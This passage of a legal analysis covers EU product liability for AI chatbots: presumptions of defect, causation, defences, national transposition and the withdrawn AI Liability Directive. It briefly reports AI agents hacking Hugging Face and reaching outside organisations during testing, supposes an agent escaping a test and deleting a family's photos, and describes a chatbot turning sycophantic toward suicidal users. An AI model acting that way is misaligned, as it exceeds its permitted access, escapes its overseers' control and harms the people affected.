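| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely | Anna would have to explain the model's inner workings |

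The presumption for obvious malfunctions is hard to apply to chatbots. Recital 46's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The European Law Institute observes that a court first needs some idea of what the product should never do. Anna can argue that an assistant for country walks should never call a death cap edible. The companies can reply that fluent but false answers are a known weakness of language models, and that nothing about this answer looked like a malfunction.

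The drafters clearly had AI in mind when they wrote the presumption for excessive difficulty. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but need not prove them. She then has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. The companies might object that anyone can test a chatbot by asking it questions. That objection is reasonable when the claim concerns a single question about a mushroom, but less so when it concerns months of conversation that nobody can rerun.

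Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions. The retailer might produce a log in which the assistant warned Anna not to eat the mushroom, or laboratory evidence that a different mushroom in her meal caused the poisoning. The presumptions apply only to claims under the directive. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have created others for fault-based claims.

### When the user acts on the advice

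The companies' best argument on causation is that Anna picked, cooked and ate the mushroom herself. The directive does not address this point. The European Law Institute says it is not enough that the harm would not have happened without the defect. National laws add conditions, such as that the harm was foreseeable or sufficiently direct, and EU law allows these differences unless they make the directive ineffective. Anna should do well under a foreseeability test because she had asked about eating the mushroom. National methods of proof also differ. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, notes that France and Italy allow claimants to prove causation by presumptions that are "serious, precise and concordant".

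Suicide is a more difficult case. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that their teenage son Adam used ChatGPT from September 2024 until the day he died in April 2025, first for homework and later as a trusted companion, and that it became his "suicide coach". Under the directive, the death would clearly be recoverable damage. National law would decide whether the victim's act broke the causal chain and how to treat other possible causes, such as bullying. The presumption of a causal link could help a family as similar cases accumulate, because recital 47 relies mainly on such cases to establish what a defect typically causes. But it is a presumption of fact, and may not resolve the legal question of whether a person's own decision ends the company's responsibility.

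A court that accepts causation can still reduce the award under Article 13 if the user was also at fault. If it found Anna 25% to blame for not checking a field guide, she would receive €111,000 instead of €148,000. Article 13 does not allow a reduction for the actions of third parties. The retailer would owe the same amount even if a prankster had planted the false description on a web page the assistant consulted, provided the assistant was defective.

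### The companies' defences

Under Article 11, companies must prove any defence they rely on. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use that defence if the defect results from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, as the provider of a chatbot on its own servers almost always can. Companies also have a defence if the defect results from complying with the law, but recital 49 limits it to cases where compliance was precisely the reason for the defect.

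Anna must also sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. An ordinary update does not restart that ten-year period, but a substantial modification does.

The most uncertain defence for chatbots is in Article 11(1)(e), under which a company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. *Development risks defence in the digital age* calls this one of the most problematic aspects of adapting product liability to digital products. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. The tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently is common knowledge, so the defence should fail if the court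 defines the defect that broadly. A company would do better to define it narrowly, for instance as a failure to recognise death caps photographed in poor light, and to argue that no available test could have revealed it. That argument looks weak at an error rate of 7%, but it would be much stronger for a mistake that appeared once in ten million conversations.

A manufacturer that still controls its software does not automatically lose this defence, because Article 11(2) removes only the defence that the defect arose after the product went on the market. But Article 11(1)(e) limits it by referring to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. A company could argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. However, Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the words "or during the period" would achieve little if companies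 could ignore them. If the period of control counts, the provider of a hosted chatbot has to keep up with research and user reports for as long as it controls the system. If another user had reported the same mistake a month before Anna's walk, the defence would probably fail. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers may be unable to update those copies, so a court might then consider only what was discoverable when the developer released the model.

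## National law, late transposition and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The defence for undiscoverable defects is one of the few parts of the directive that member states can change. Article 18 lets them keep existing laws that hold companies liable for such defects, or introduce new ones for specific categories of products. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states. Germany keeps the defence for everything except genetic engineering products. A chatbot company could therefore be liable in Finland for an undiscoverable defect but not in Germany.

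### What national law can still decide

Such differences are exceptions to Article 3 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which bans divergent national rules. Lawyers call this ban full or maximum harmonisation. Under Article 2(4), the directive does not affect national law on claims based on something other than a product's defectiveness, such as a contract or the defendant's fault. Anna's strict product liability claim over the death cap should therefore follow much the same rules in every member state, but a negligence claim over the same meal could succeed in one country and fail in another.

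Recital 8 confines the ban on divergent national rules to matters within the directive's scope. If companies persuaded the CJEU that a chatbot's answers are information and so fall outside the directive, member states could write their own rules for those answers, including strict ones, and the companies might face 27 different sets of rules. The CJEU accepted a similar national rule in the French mattress case, where it let France hold public hospitals strictly liable under national law because the directive did not cover them as service providers.

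National drafts already differ on points the directive was meant to harmonise. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding language for the presumption that helps claimants who face excessive difficulties of proof, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that Lithuania's draft omitted the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised. The omission could matter to someone who suffered distress but no diagnosable illness after months of using a companion chatbot. A Lithuanian court would probably have to read the requirement back into the statute, because Article 3 forbids national rules that are more generous to claimants as well as less generous ones.

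### The starting date

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. As first published, Article 2(1) applied the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force only for products from before that date, so under the original wording neither directive covered products that first went on sale on 9 December 2026.

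The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December", correcting what it treated as an obvious error in every language version. The Official Journal published the correction on 7 May 2026. Older guides still give the uncorrected date.

### When an update makes an old chatbot new

A chatbot released in September 2026 initially falls under the 1985 directive, which may not cover software. Whether its users ever benefit from the new rules depends on what counts as a new product. For physical goods, EU product law applies to each item separately, so a kettle sold in 2027 is new even if its design dates from 2020. A hosted chatbot is not sold as separate items. A court could treat each new subscription as a new supply, but Article 4(8) refers to the *first* time a company makes a product available, and the company would argue that this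 happened in September.

The safer route for a claimant is to show that the company has substantially modified the chatbot since then. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product that goes back on the market is a new product. In recital 40, the European Union legislature extends this to software updates and to changes that result from an AI system's continuous learning, and dates the new product from the moment of the change. The two conditions in Article 4(18), an unforeseen change to the product and a new or greater danger, apply here as they do to outside modifiers. For the September chatbot, the test might work out as follows:

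- A security patch in January leaves the chatbot's performance and purpose alone, so the old rules continue to apply.
- In March the company adds image recognition and advertises it for identifying mushrooms. This creates a new function and a new hazard, so the modification is substantial unless the original risk assessment foresaw the change.
- By May the chatbot has learned from its users to agree with almost anything they say, including when they are suicidal. Recital 40 covers this kind of change, but the claimant may have trouble proving when it happened and that the company had not foreseen it.
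- In June the company replaces the underlying model and keeps the name. A court could treat the replacement as a new product without applying the test at all.

The January patch shows that Jones Day is too broad about updates when it writes that any substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring a product under the directive. The article, which is the binding text, requires a change in both function and risk, although Recital 39 treats either change as enough.

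The exception for foreseen changes gives companies a reason to write long risk assessments that predict every feature they might add. But if a company predicted a dangerous feature and then released it without safeguards, a claimant could use that assessment as evidence. She may also need the assessment to show that the directive applies, but Article 9 entitles her to see it only if the directive applies. A sensible court would order disclosure once she had shown that a substantial modification was plausible. These difficulties should fade within a few years, since companies rarely keep a chatbot on the same model for long.

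### Which states are ready

With less than four months to go before the deadline, Reed Smith sorted the member states into four groups:

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
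| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since transposed the directive. Its parliament passed a new product liability act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not introduced a bill.

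National statutes could also affect the information exclusion, which appears only in a recital of the directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) summarises the Hungarian definition of a product and the Croatian draft, and both summaries mention software but no exception for information. Slides on the German bill from the medical technology association BVMed (2026) list media files, e-books and pure source code as outside the definition, but do not attribute this to the bill's wording. If a state put the exclusion in its statute, a chatbot company could cite a binding national rule instead of a recital. The national court would still have to interpret that rule in line with the directive, and the CJEU would have final authority over the directive's meaning.

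### What a claimant can do in a late state

Suppose Anna lives in Vienna, the chatbot goes on the market in January 2027, and Austria still has no new law. She cannot rely directly on the directive against the retailer, because a directive binds member states and does not itself impose duties on private parties. The CJEU confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994), in which a woman signed up for an English correspondence course at Milan's central station and then wanted to cancel. A directive gave consumers that right, but Italy had not transposed it in time, so she could not use it against the company.

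The court pointed to two other remedies, both of which would be open to Anna. Under the first, national courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can once the deadline has passed. But they do not have to contradict the law's plain wording, and Austria's 1988 act defines a product as a tangible movable thing. An Austrian judge would have to read that definition very broadly to include a chatbot on a remote server.

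Anna's other option is to claim compensation from Austria. She would have to show that the directive was meant to give her rights, that Austria's breach was sufficiently serious, and that the breach caused her loss. The CJEU held in *Dillenkofer* (1996) that taking no measures to transpose a directive by the deadline is in itself a sufficiently serious breach. Causation is harder to prove, because she must show that she would have won against the retailer under a properly transposed law. Austria could answer that a chatbot's advice is information, so the directive would not have helped her. The dispute over recital 13 might then reach the CJEU in a case against Austria rather than an AI company.

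Suing in Germany would not normally avoid the problem, since under EU choice-of-law rules the law of the country where the victim lives generally applies if the company marketed the product there. A late Austrian law might close the gap retroactively if parliament passed it in 2027 but kept the draft's rule that it applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, though companies would probably object. Anna can also bring a contract or fault-based claim in the meantime.

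### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

Fault-based claims over AI are hard to prove because the victim has to connect a company's carelessness to a particular output of a system she cannot inspect. The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, the same day as the new product liability directive, to make these claims easier to prove without creating a new ground of liability. According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, the directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in the victim's favour.

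In a hypothetical case outside the Product Liability Directive, Ben applies for a warehouse job, and a recruitment chatbot interviews him and gives him a low score. He believes the chatbot penalises applicants who have taken time off to care for relatives. The directive does not cover the €12,000 he loses in wages, because it is pure economic loss, and under recital 24 discrimination does not by itself trigger liability either. Ben therefore has to prove that the developer was at fault, that the fault led to the low score, and that the score cost him the job.

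Recruitment systems are high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so their developers must check the training data for bias. Under the proposal, Ben could have asked a court to order the developer to disclose those checks, after making his claim plausible and trying to get the evidence himself. If the developer refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty to check the data.

Under the presumption of causality, once Ben had shown that the developer skipped the checks and that this was reasonably likely to have influenced his score, the court would have presumed that it did. The developer could have rebutted this by retraining the system on properly checked data and showing that Ben still scored badly. Even with the presumption, Ben would have had to prove that a better score would have got him the job.

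The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped Anna much less. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the disclosure tool would not have covered it. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption of a causal link would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The Product Liability Directive already gives her comparable tools for her poisoning claim. To recover the €15,000 she lost on the chatbot's share tips, she would first have needed a national law that compensates losses from careless financial advice when the parties have no contract, and many legal systems are reluctant to allow such claims.

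### How the proposal failed

Parliament suspended work on the proposed AI Liability Directive until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission supplied an updated version in July 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" among lawmakers, as quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, and said it would assess whether to try another proposal or a different approach. The formal notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

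The evidence for the prediction that the Commission gave as its reason is mixed. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing, and the German conservative Axel Voss, who led work on the file in Parliament, had not yet produced his draft report. However, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later said there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". Parliament was also split, and in May 2025 its Internal Market Committee voted 32 to 15 to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

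The European Parliament's internal market committee made the most detailed case for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive. It argued that the AI Act and the new product liability directive already placed heavier duties on AI companies, that the Commission had no market data, and that its impact assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*. The proposal also left each country's definition of fault in place, so companies would have had to learn EU evidence rules on top of 27 national laws. That is a real burden if nobody can point to victims who lost their cases because they lacked those rules.

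Voss thought the number of national laws was a reason to legislate. According to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would harmonise European rules without burdening companies, but also said he would consider dropping it if it added no value. He and the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, asked the Commission to include an updated version in its next package of digital reforms, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Benifei answers the claim that existing law suffices by arguing that the AI Act's fines punish a company without compensating anyone.

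He is right about cases like Ben's, where the product liability directive gives no claim. The supporters of withdrawal have the better argument for physical injuries, where the new directive makes proof easier and does not require claimants to show fault. Their argument from the AI Act is weaker now that the EU has delayed a core part of the Act.

According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, a study that Parliament published on 24 July 2025 found that neither directive dealt adequately with the risks of high-risk AI and called for a dedicated strict liability regime. Ben would no longer have to prove fault if such a regime covered his kind of loss. But a regime confined to high-risk systems would exclude most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, as the disclosure tool would have.

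### The debate of October 2026

MEPs argued over the withdrawal again on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate about global AI governance. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Kokalari argued that Europe could shape global rules only if it also led in developing AI. Voss again broke with many in his political group by calling for liability requirements, as part of an international inspection regime modelled on nuclear oversight. Síkela defended the withdrawal, pointing to the AI Act and the product liability directive as existing cover.

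The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer has to pay. From 9 December, the EU's product liability rules explicitly cover software as well as goods like chargers, which weakens the comparison as an argument for new legislation for consumers. But van Sparrentak also wants a liability act to cover the testing and development of AI, where the directive offers much less.

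### Harm to companies and harm during testing

According to Stanciuc, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to incidents in which agents reached external organisations during testing.

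Hugging Face could not claim under the directive even if the agents had been finished products on general sale. Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings). A company can sue only in a person's place, as Anna's health insurer could to recover her hospital costs. Self-employed people qualify, but the exclusions for work property and work data would defeat many of their claims.

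The directive may not cover a private individual harmed by a product still in testing, because it applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Under Article 4(9), a product not yet on the market is put into service when someone first uses it commercially in the EU. Suppose an unreleased agent escapes from a test in a company's Dublin office and deletes a French family's photographs. The family can argue that the test was commercial use, since the company tests models in order to sell them, and that Article 4(10) includes companies that make products for their own use. The company can reply that testing comes before use. Recital 26's examples of products put into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices, which are normally finished by that point.

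The company's reading fits the recital better, but Article 4(9) makes no exception for tests, and a court might not want to create one for a test that had reached the outside world. The first use has to take place in the Union, so the family's case would be much weaker if the company had run the test in California. It would be much stronger if customers in Europe could already use the same model.

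The family and Hugging Face could both still bring fault-based claims under national law, but the developer would hold the records of what went wrong. The AI Liability Directive would have covered businesses as well as individuals, but its disclosure rules might not have applied to those records, because an experimental agent is not necessarily a high-risk system. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.
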